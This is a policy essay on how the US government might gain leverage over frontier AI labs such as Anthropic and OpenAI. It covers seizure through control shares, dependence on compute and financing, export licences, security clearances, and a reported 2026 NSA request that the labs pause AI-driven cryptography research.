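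Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the government could control Anthropic without buying the whole company, by taking 51 percent of the voting stock and appointing the board. Even that may be unnecessary, because Anthropic has separated control from ownership to an unusual degree. Under the structure in its prospectus, one special share lets a trust appoint a majority of the directors, and another gives a company belonging to the founders 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share carries any claim on profits or assets, and nearly all of the company's $1.4 trillion value belongs to other shareholders.

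Porcaro thinks the two shares would cost something, since control of Anthropic has value, but the price could be far below $1.4 trillion. The last two rows below use hypothetical values for control, and the comparison is with the administration's $892.6 billion defense request.

| What the government takes | Compensation | Compared with the defense request |
|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic's stock | $1.4 trillion | 157% |
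| An ordinary 51% stake | $714 billion | 80% |
| The two control shares, if control is worth 10% | $140 billion | 16% |
| The two control shares, if control is worth 1% | $14 billion | 1.6% |

At 1 percent, the price would be close to the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomous systems in a single year.

Courts generally measure compensation by the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. This rule helps Porcaro's argument, because the trust and the founders' company would lose power but no claim to profits. Ordinary shareholders would argue that the seizure had destroyed the value of their stock, but Porcaro thinks their case may be surprisingly weak if the government keeps the business running. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may already put its mission ahead of profit, and the prospectus warns that the trust may act against shareholders'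 financial interests.

Getting legal authority for a takeover may be harder than paying for one. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Porcaro expects shareholders to raise the same objection, and he concedes that judges might be skeptical of such a novel maneuver. The Cairo Review essay also raises unresolved questions about liability, intellectual property and antitrust. It predicts that the government will consider a takeover only after a crisis or after milder measures have failed.

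A partial government stake is less far-fetched. The Cairo Review reports that in June Trump expressed interest in public ownership of shares in leading labs, and the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. Buying shares with a lab's agreement would avoid the questions about seizure, but a minority stake might give the government little control.

Porcaro's method would work better at some labs than at others. OpenAI's board answers to a nonprofit that owns 26 percent of the company, so the government might take over the nonprofit's right to appoint directors without buying the rest. At Alphabet, the founders' shares carry ten votes each but also a normal claim on profits, and the government would have to pay for both.

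Controlling the board also would not give the government control of the staff. When the government owned an aircraft plant during the Cold War, the machines stayed in place no matter who managed them. Porcaro warns that Anthropic's engineers could leave after a seizure, and other labs would be eager to hire them. The government would then own the existing models but might lack the people to build the next one.

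## Can computing power and its financing make labs depend on government?

A lab needs compute (chips, data centers and electricity) as well as engineers to build its next model. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 cents of every dollar it took in, according to Sean's newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Without compute, a lab could not train new models or run the ones it already sells, so compute is critical in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense. This dependence gives the government power only if it controls a supply that the lab can't replace.

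### Who supplies the labs

Private companies supply nearly all of the labs' computing power. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent finished data centers from cloud companies, while Google and xAI run their own. Utilities or on-site gas turbines supply the electricity. Investors and lenders pay for the construction.

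Labs sign for this capacity years ahead. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The November 2 filing lists these minimum payments:

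| Supplier | Minimum Anthropic must pay | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| All other commitments | $619.2 billion | Various |

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it uses less capacity, but about $213.8 billion of the total covers deals that a party can still end or that depend on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments.

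The government has little compute to offer. El Capitan, the Energy Department's supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons, has about 44,500 AMD processors and cost about $600 million. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent that much on compute in less than six days. The department's largest announced AI machine, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, and the department is relying on Nvidia and Oracle to build it. One agreement with Google, in October 2025, gave Anthropic access to up to a million of Google's chips. The chips differ in power, so the counts are only a rough guide, but no federal machine could replace a lab's private suppliers.

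During the Cold War, the government owned many of the factories where contractors built its aircraft, whereas for AI, agencies rent computing from the same cloud companies that the labs use.

### Federal land, power and permits

Officials can supply something a lab needs, or they can obstruct private companies that are already willing to supply it. If they supply it, they can attach conditions, as with federal land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find sites to lease to AI developers. Companies that built there would have had to help the government evaluate the security risks of their models. Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept the idea of using federal land, and the Energy Department named four sites, including Savannah River, where DuPont had built its plant for the hydrogen bomb.

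A lab that dislikes the terms of a federal lease can usually build on private land, but that may become harder. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that voters in the November 2026 midterms overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centers. If such bans spread, federal land could become much more valuable, because local zoning often has less force there. This is an inference, since no lab is known to have accepted federal conditions because it had no other site.

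A federal body did supply a frontier lab with electricity. In November 2024 the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, approved 150 megawatts for xAI's data center in Memphis. The board had discretion because it must approve any customer that wants more than 100 megawatts, and the president appoints and can remove its members. But xAI also generated power at the site with gas turbines, for which the county health department later issued a permit.

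Most labs can avoid federal utilities by building elsewhere. Once a lab has built a data center, however, moving is no longer practical. The utility then has more leverage over the lab, because a data center is useless without electricity, much as a Cold War aircraft plant was useless without military orders.

States and counties issue most construction and air permits. A project needs federal approval in some cases, such as building on federal land or filling certain wetlands. Trump's July 2025 order told agencies to speed up approvals for large data centers, so federal officials have mostly used this power to help the industry.

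Congress is also considering a permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) describes it as loaded with giveaways to the AI sector. The bill would make labs more dependent on government only if it let officials speed up some companies' projects and not others.

### Tariffs, overseas sites and priority orders

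Chips are harder to replace than land. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president impose tariffs on imports that the Commerce Department has found to threaten national security. Trump used this power in January 2026 to put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips, but he exempted chips meant for American data centers.

The exemption spared the labs most of the tariff's cost, so they would lose money if it ended. Suppose imported chips accounted for half of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay within a year, and suppliers passed on the whole tariff. Ending the exemption would then cost the company $8.8 billion, or 88 times what it could earn in a year from its Pentagon agreement.

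A general tariff would be a poor way to punish one lab, because its competitors buy similar chips and would pay it too. Officials could target one lab much more precisely if they granted exemptions company by company.

The government has more discretion over data centers abroad, because it can require a license to export advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, with each allowed the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips. OpenAI was planning a large campus with G42 and xAI was planning a data center with Humain, so officials were deciding on something two frontier labs wanted.

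Labs can replace an overseas site by building in the United States, where they don't need an export license for the chips. Building there becomes harder if American communities refuse data centers or the grid can't supply them. Domestic obstacles and export licensing could therefore give the government more leverage together than either would alone.

The government could use priority orders under the Defense Production Act to get chips or cloud capacity ahead of a lab. The Pentagon routinely uses such orders for ordinary military goods, but no known order has taken AI chips or cloud capacity away from a lab.

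In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who used to work at a frontier lab, points out that redirecting chip orders takes months or years, while officials could hand an existing data center to another user within weeks. A lab that lost capacity that suddenly would have to find more at short notice, which Anthropic's experience suggests is expensive. In a filing quoted by Rijo, the company said that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year agreements.

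### Could pressure on suppliers reach a lab?

The same essay suggests that officials could press chip suppliers to deliver to cooperative labs first. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has shown that the government has done it. But the suppliers have business with the government, and some have already yielded to government pressure over their own products.

Nvidia is the clearest example. In April 2025 the government told the company it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and orders it could no longer use. In August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales in return for licenses. From this we can infer that a company willing to share revenue to keep a market open might also change the order in which it ships chips, especially if nobody outside could tell why a delivery was late.

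A lab's access to money and chips can depend on a lawsuit to which it isn't a party. In 2024, after a judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolized online search, the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google's support would help its competitors, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. The department was trying to restore competition in search, and there is no sign that it meant to punish Anthropic. Google and Amazon both face federal antitrust cases, so when officials ask them for favors, they could have the same worry that AT&T's president had about Sandia.

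Threatening to withhold federal contracts from the cloud companies would be weaker. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion from December 2022 to mid-2028. If the Pentagon spent the full amount, the four together would receive about $1.6 billion a year. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year, by Sean's arithmetic. Other federal contracts, some of them classified, narrow the gap, but a cloud company that dropped Anthropic to protect its Pentagon sales would probably lose money.

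The suppliers' behavior in 2026 fits this. Google signed its hosting deal with Anthropic in March, after Hegseth had told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Amazon signed in April, after Judge Lin had suspended Hegseth's order, so it took little legal risk. Both companies already owned part of Anthropic, and they may have doubted that Hegseth could enforce the order.

In November, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC together bought about $26 billion of Anthropic's stock, according to Anthropic (2026). One of the two designations against the company was still in force at the time. If officials had been pressing these suppliers to avoid Anthropic, they had little success.

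Anthropic may be most exposed to government pressure through SpaceX, which reportedly rents it compute. A full quarter's rent would equal 38 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. SpaceX has launch contracts to protect, and its xAI division competes with Anthropic, so it would have a commercial reason to go along with officials who wanted to hurt Anthropic. But it would have to give up $15 billion a year in rent, and no evidence has emerged that anyone has asked it to.

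A cloud company also has reason to resist because cutting off a lab it depends on heavily would be expensive. Amazon's $110 billion minimum is about 19 percent of the value of all the services that its cloud customers have signed for but not yet received.

### The backstop that OpenAI withdrew

Even if officials can't easily control the machines, they might control their financing. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity and perhaps government would help finance its data centers. She mentioned a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would let the financing happen.

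Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Lenders then charge less interest and will lend more of a project's cost. A guarantee can be worth billions to a company even if the government never pays anything, and officials can attach conditions before they sign.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its commitments. Sam Altman wrote the next day that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed them for chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if a leading American AI company failed, others would take its place.

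The reaction suggests that a lab cannot count on a rescue. But OpenAI had written to the White House a week earlier. It asked for tax credits and loans, according to The People United's campaign letter *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*. One request was to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. A tax credit creates less dependence than a guarantee, because any company that meets the conditions can claim it without officials' approval.

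### What the government got from Intel

Intel shows what can happen when a company needs public money and officials control when it arrives. Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024, and it had not yet received several billion dollars it had won in grants that Congress funded for chip factories. In August 2025, two weeks after Trump called for its chief executive to resign, the company agreed to give the government a stake of about 10 percent in exchange for $8.9 billion, which combined the unpaid grants with funds for a secure chip program.

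The government originally offered most of this money without asking for shares, so Intel made a substantial concession to get it, as one would expect of a company in financial trouble. The stake gave officials less control than its size suggests, because the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

The government might also acquire a stake in a frontier lab another way. By June 2026 Trump had taken stakes in Intel and IBM and planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them, although no legal mechanism for this existed, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026). The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) that OpenAI was in early talks in July about giving the government a 5 percent stake. At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would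 be worth $42.5 billion.

Giving the government a $42.5 billion stake wouldn't make OpenAI financially dependent on it. The stake might instead give the government a financial reason to depend on OpenAI, because the government would lose money by keeping OpenAI's models off the market. Anthropic would have more to fear from such a deal, since the government can delay its releases and would own part of its competitor.

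Kyrylenko (2026) argues in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, a conservative magazine article, that government stakes would concentrate still more power in Washington. The government's stake in Intel is passive, which suggests that the effect depends on what rights come with the shares. But officials who also license a company's exports may be able to influence it without voting rights.

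### Falling shares and fixed bills

In late 2026, it became easier to imagine AI labs depending on federal money. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent between October 6 and November 20, which Bomey blames on declining confidence, tightening credit and a scandal involving the company's chief executive. On November 20, Anthropic's first full day of trading, its shares fell 8.5 percent to $88.91, still above the $83 offering price. On November 25, infrastructure companies' shares were still falling, but Anthropic's closed higher (Deutscher 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*).

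A falling share price makes a company's next funding round harder and lowers the value of the stock that employees receive as pay, but the company keeps the money it has already raised. The danger for a lab is that its compute bills stay the same while its revenue or access to investors shrinks. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring, and that it plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

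Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then received about $117.6 billion, before fees, from its public offering and the sale to suppliers. The total is 3.5 times what it must pay under its commitments in the year after September.

A rough estimate of how long the money would last if investors gave Anthropic nothing more assumes that the company pays the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, spread evenly after the first year, and that its other costs stay at about $23 billion a year, close to their third-quarter pace. The estimate ignores taxes, interest and any commitments Anthropic could cancel.

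| Annual revenue from October 2026 | Compared with the third quarter's pace | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | Unchanged | Late 2030 |
| $34 billion | Half | Mid-2029 |
| $17 billion | A quarter | Early 2029 |

Even after losing three-quarters of its sales overnight, Anthropic could pay its bills for more than two years. That would give it time to renegotiate, cut costs or look for private buyers before it had to ask for federal help. But the first row shows that even with steady sales, at a level that would have seemed enormous a year earlier, the company would eventually run out of money, so its commitments make sense only if it keeps growing. Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has signed for.

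A slump would also reduce some of the labs' computing bills. Cloud companies get paid only as they deliver capacity, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered. If tight credit stopped suppliers from building, Anthropic would owe less, though it would also have less compute.

The essay by jhallard describes how political pressure could lead to a bailout. A public fight with the government frightens investors, the lab's valuation falls, and it can no longer pay for the compute it has ordered. Officials then guarantee its loans in return for board seats, reporting requirements and more classified work. Anthropic's experience in 2026 contradicts the early steps. It raised $65 billion three months after its fight with the Pentagon and completed a record stock offering five months after the export order. Investors knew about the disputes and bought anyway, though they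 might have been less willing to back a lab with slower growth.

OpenAI is harder to judge because it doesn't publish comparable accounts. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company had given investors a lower target of about $600 billion through 2030. Even that would average well over $100 billion a year, more than twice its annualized revenue in September 2026. OpenAI therefore relies more heavily on continued growth and new money than Anthropic does.

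So far OpenAI has looked for private guarantors. In July 2026 Nvidia was reportedly considering whether to backstop a $250 billion loan for a new OpenAI campus (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus*, 2026). A chip supplier can be a good substitute for the Treasury while AI is booming, but its guarantee is worth least in a slump, when a borrower is most likely to need it. Anthropic's sale of stock to its suppliers has some of the same weakness, since suppliers that lose money on AI will have less to invest. If private guarantors all weakened together, the government could become the only guarantor left, and its money would then meet the tests of importance, discretion and alternatives.

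A rescue can give the government control over a company, as it did with General Motors. In March 2009, while the company was surviving on federal loans, the Obama administration made its chief executive resign. The government later took about 60 percent of the shares. General Motors had almost no defense income to lose, so the government's power came from the company's need for cash alone.

A frontier lab in the same position might not get the offer. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to reject public money for the industry under all circumstances, and some conservatives object to government stakes. Officials can't trade money for obedience if Congress refuses to provide the money. But they may not need a new law for smaller sums. Trump's July 2025 order on data centers told the Commerce Department to offer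 large projects financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and purchase commitments.

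## Can security clearances and secrecy rules make labs depend on government?

A frontier lab can borrow from private lenders and rent private data centers, but only the US government can clear it to handle American secrets, and officials have wide discretion over whom they trust. Access to secrets therefore easily meets the tests of alternatives and discretion. It does less well on the test of importance, because OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from customers who don't need a cleared supplier. Secrecy rules would matter much more to a lab if officials applied them to the lab's own discoveries. In the fall of 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, reportedly moved in that direction by asking leading labs to pause some of their research.

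### From sponsorship to approval

A personnel clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets after a background check. A facility clearance does the same for a company and, despite its name, concerns the company's owners and managers rather than a building. The company must also satisfy officials about foreign ownership, control or influence, meaning any power foreign interests have over its decisions. A model can't run on a classified network until an official responsible for that network signs an authorization to operate, accepting the security risk that remains after testing.

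A lab cannot start this process alone. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, explains that a company may not apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a contractor that already has one must sponsor it and show a real need for classified access. The process then goes roughly like this:

1. The sponsor sends its request to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles clearances for the Defense Department.
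2. Within 20 days of DCSA's acceptance, the lab submits ownership charts, governance documents and a signed form about its foreign ties.
3. By day 45, its key managers submit their fingerprints and requests for background investigations.
4. DCSA and the lab negotiate a remedy for any foreign influence, and DCSA decides whether to clear the company.
5. If the lab wants to keep classified material on its premises, it needs a separate approval.

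At least one senior manager, a security officer and an official who watches for insider threats must hold clearances, although one person may fill two of these roles. DCSA can also require other people who influence the company's management to hold clearances, or make the company formally exclude them from access to classified information. At Anthropic, these people could plausibly include the trustees who appoint most of its directors.

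Paperwork causes much of the delay. Jones reports that DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and sends back 67 percent of them as incomplete. DCSA publishes no average time for a facility clearance, but undated Department of Defense slides put it at 180 days, or about a year for a company that has to address foreign ownership. For individual employees, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives DCSA's figures for industry, and *DCSA Processing Times* gives figures for the whole government.

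| Approval | Time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | 180 days | Average, undated | Department of Defense |
| Remedy for foreign ownership | About 1 year | Rough estimate, undated | Department of Defense |
| Top Secret, contractors' staff | 227 days | Fastest 90 percent of cases, late 2025 | ClearanceJobs |
| Secret, contractors' staff | 156 days | Same | ClearanceJobs |
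| Top Secret, government-wide | 205 days | Late 2025, without time spent on the form | *DCSA Processing Times* |
| Secret, government-wide | 92 days | Same | *DCSA Processing Times* |

Some of these stages overlap, so adding their times would overstate the total. The times are also less exact than they look. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, the Government Accountability Office found in December 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate.

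A lab that stores classified information will probably have to build a secure room and write procedures for handling and destroying documents, according to Adamo Security's *A Guide to Navigating the Facility Security Clearance Process*. It also has to adapt its product to classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet, so it can't update its model there whenever it likes or monitor for misuse as it does with ordinary customers.

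Labs can avoid some of this work. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude would run on Amazon's cloud inside a Palantir system already approved for secret data. A lab can also put its classified work in a subsidiary, as some companies do according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*. If the subsidiary does all of that work, a federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile lets officials exclude the parent from access instead of clearing it. AT&T similarly kept Sandia in a separate corporation. A lab has less to fear from losing its clearance when its secret work is more separate from the rest of its business.

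### What can officials take away?

A facility clearance doesn't expire, but DCSA can revoke it or, less drastically, invalidate it. A company with an invalidated clearance can't take on new classified contracts but can continue existing ones if the customer agrees. Jones reports that DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025, invalidated 24 and revoked none. So few invalidations and revocations could mean that officials seldom threaten either step, or that companies fix problems before officials carry out the threat.

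Without a clearance, a lab would lose its classified sales, but all of Anthropic's defense work made up only about 1 percent of its revenue in early 2026. Banks, software companies and individual subscribers could keep using Claude. A clearance also does little to help a lab win these customers, because federal rules forbid companies to use it in advertising.

Threat intelligence from the government may be worth more to a lab than sales to the government. Foreign intelligence services would like to steal model weights, and the NSA may know which of them are trying and how. A lab without a clearance could still buy some information of this kind from private security firms, and officials could warn it without revealing their sources, but it would probably learn less, and later. This gives labs a reason besides revenue to stay on good terms with the government, though it is hard to imagine a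 lab giving up an important principle for better briefings.

A clearance also doesn't oblige anyone to buy from the company that holds it. Anthropic had a clearance when Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

Many Cold War contractors had much more to lose. In 1962, Grumman's Defense Department and NASA orders equaled 92 percent of its sales. If only half of those orders had required classified access, losing its clearance would have threatened orders equal to 46 percent of its sales. The actual share was probably higher, since Grumman made combat aircraft. Its engineers could not have designed the next fighter without access to the Navy's secret requirements.

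Officials could also influence who managed a contractor by revoking one person's clearance. In 1953 the Navy revoked the clearance of William Greene, the general manager of a Maryland company that made equipment for the armed services. The company dismissed him, and he later worked as a draftsman for much lower pay. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene because neither Congress nor the president had authorized the Pentagon to act without letting him confront the witnesses against him. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court gave officials broad latitude over who gets a clearance. If an executive at a frontier lab lost a clearance, the lab could move that person to its commercial business, which is nearly all of the company.

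### Foreign researchers and foreign money

Only US citizens can normally hold a personnel clearance, and non-citizens get limited access only in rare cases. Frontier labs hire from around the world, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The labs do not publish the citizenship of their research staff, but the think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. Many of those who studied abroad have since become citizens or could, so these figures overstate how many people could not get a clearance.

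A lab with a large classified program would still have to divide its staff. An American researcher who learned something useful on a secret project could not share it with a Canadian colleague who lacked clearance. Aircraft makers had this problem too, but most of their work was for the military, so they could hire with clearances in mind. A lab that organized its research around clearances would risk losing staff to competitors, which is a good reason to keep secret work small.

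Foreign money is easier to deal with. The US Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* lists remedies that become stricter as a foreign investor's power grows. A board resolution is enough if the investor doesn't own enough voting stock to elect a director. If the investor is entitled to a board seat but lacks effective control, the company signs a security control agreement. If the investor owns or controls the company, a special security agreement also limits what secrets the company can see. When influence comes from something other than ownership, the company can have independent directors or a special committee oversee security, according to the eCFR, the government's online federal regulations.

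Japan's SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, but neither investment gives the investor control. Porcaro thought the split between ownership and control at Anthropic might make the company cheap to seize. The same split makes foreign investment in it less of a problem.

The government may soon ask many more companies about their investors. In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed a rule that would make many contractors disclose their owners and reduce foreign influence even if they do only unclassified work, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026) adds that the rule could cover some commercial-type contracts if a senior official saw a national security risk. Public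 comments closed on July 6, according to the Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026). Under such a rule, a lab might have to explain its shareholders to DCSA to sell the Pentagon an ordinary chatbot, though it could still refuse and give up the sale.

### Can the government make a lab's discovery secret?

A rule that made a lab's own results secret would be much harder for the lab to ignore than the clearance system, which it can ignore if it never asks for government secrets.

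Ordinary classification seems poorly suited to making labs depend on government. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. They may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. If Anthropic's staff discover something with Anthropic's model on rented chips, the government has no obvious claim to it. That changes if the lab does the work under a government contract or agrees to move it into a government-run program.

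The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private discoveries, but only when someone applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. Inventors under an order may claim compensation, but violating it can bring up to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

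In 1978 the NSA used such orders against two cryptographic inventions, a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. The government lifted both orders within months, after the inventors protested publicly. Such an order could stop a lab from patenting a new chip design or training method. But a lab could easily avoid one, because a mathematical weakness in a cipher normally can't be patented, and a lab that wants to keep a training method to itself can choose not to apply for a patent.

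The Atomic Energy Act is much stricter. It treats information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. The government holds that this covers even a bomb design that a private person works out from public sources, which is why people call such information "born secret". In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the "born secret" theory is constitutional.

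The Atomic Energy Act could affect AI labs in one narrow area. If a model worked out a viable bomb design, its answer might be Restricted Data even though nobody had leaked anything, and the lab could not freely show it to its own engineers. This makes it hard for a lab to test whether its model is dangerous, because checking the answers requires people who know the secrets. Anthropic has worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration. Labs can't get this help outside government, but they need it to make their models safe rather than to stay in business.

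The Atomic Energy Act does not cover encryption or AI research in general. In the late 1970s the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, sought legal authority over private cryptography research but did not get it. In 1981 a study group organized by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Some did, and others refused. The NSA's approach to the AI labs in 2026 has so far been closer to this voluntary arrangement than to the Atomic Energy Act.

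### The request to stop looking for weaknesses

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used one of the company's models to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to find a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

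Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

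The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). A Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds that Google agreed to pause as well. Its anonymous sources say that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November.

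The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. It defends testing models' cryptographic abilities before release as best practice, and says the companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks. The statement and the press reports could both be accurate if the labs still measure what a model can do but have stopped pursuing new attacks. The pause may also have been less complete than Reuters's sources believed. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that it is unclear whether all the labs complied. Anthropic published new results on another branch of cryptography on November 30, so any hold did not stop it from publishing all cryptography research.

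No legal order behind the request is publicly known. Reuters found that the NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules, but could not establish whether these would be binding, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The proposals include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, giving the NSA a first look at any important result, and limits on what commercial users can do. Those limits would affect the products that labs sell to everyone, whereas the ordinary clearance system does not.

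The labs may have complied because they agreed with the government. They had raised the alarm themselves, and Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. The work also earned them little, so stopping it lost them much less revenue than withdrawing a model. Anthropic had refused Hegseth's terms in February even though the penalty was far larger, which suggests that compliance depends as much on what officials ask for as on the penalty they threaten.

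But the NSA also tests the labs' most capable models before release. VandeHei reports that it sometimes delays them, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that this resembles a secret regulatory regime. A lab waiting for the NSA to review its next model has an obvious reason to grant the agency a favor. No public evidence shows that officials threatened to hold up a model, though they would hardly have needed to make the threat explicit for a lab to feel pressure.

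### Does slowing the research help?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that labs should disclose dangerous findings carefully and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so stopping those attempts weakens the grounds for trust. And no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, likewise says "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

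This argument is strong against suppressing a discovery forever, but weaker against a delay of several months while banks and agencies replace their encryption. Goldwasser's argument is also mainly about rivals who make the same discovery independently, while according to VandeHei, intelligence officials also worried that China could steal the labs' work. If theft is the main danger, confining the work to a small team makes more sense, though better security at the labs might give the same protection without stopping the research.

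The two companies cited Goldwasser's objection approvingly in their joint statement, which is odd for companies that had stopped willingly. They may have accepted the request while hoping it would not become a rule.

Losing a clearance now costs a lab perhaps 1 percent of its sales. A rule that researchers need one to study mathematics on the lab's own computers would do more harm, because officials could then decide who works on what, even at a lab that had never sold the government anything. The rule could also delay research. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A Top Secret clearance takes 227 days by DCSA's figures, about two and a half times that lead. Labs could start with people who are already cleared, but many of their cryptographers are foreign, and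 some face the prospect that officials could classify their work and bar them from reading it.
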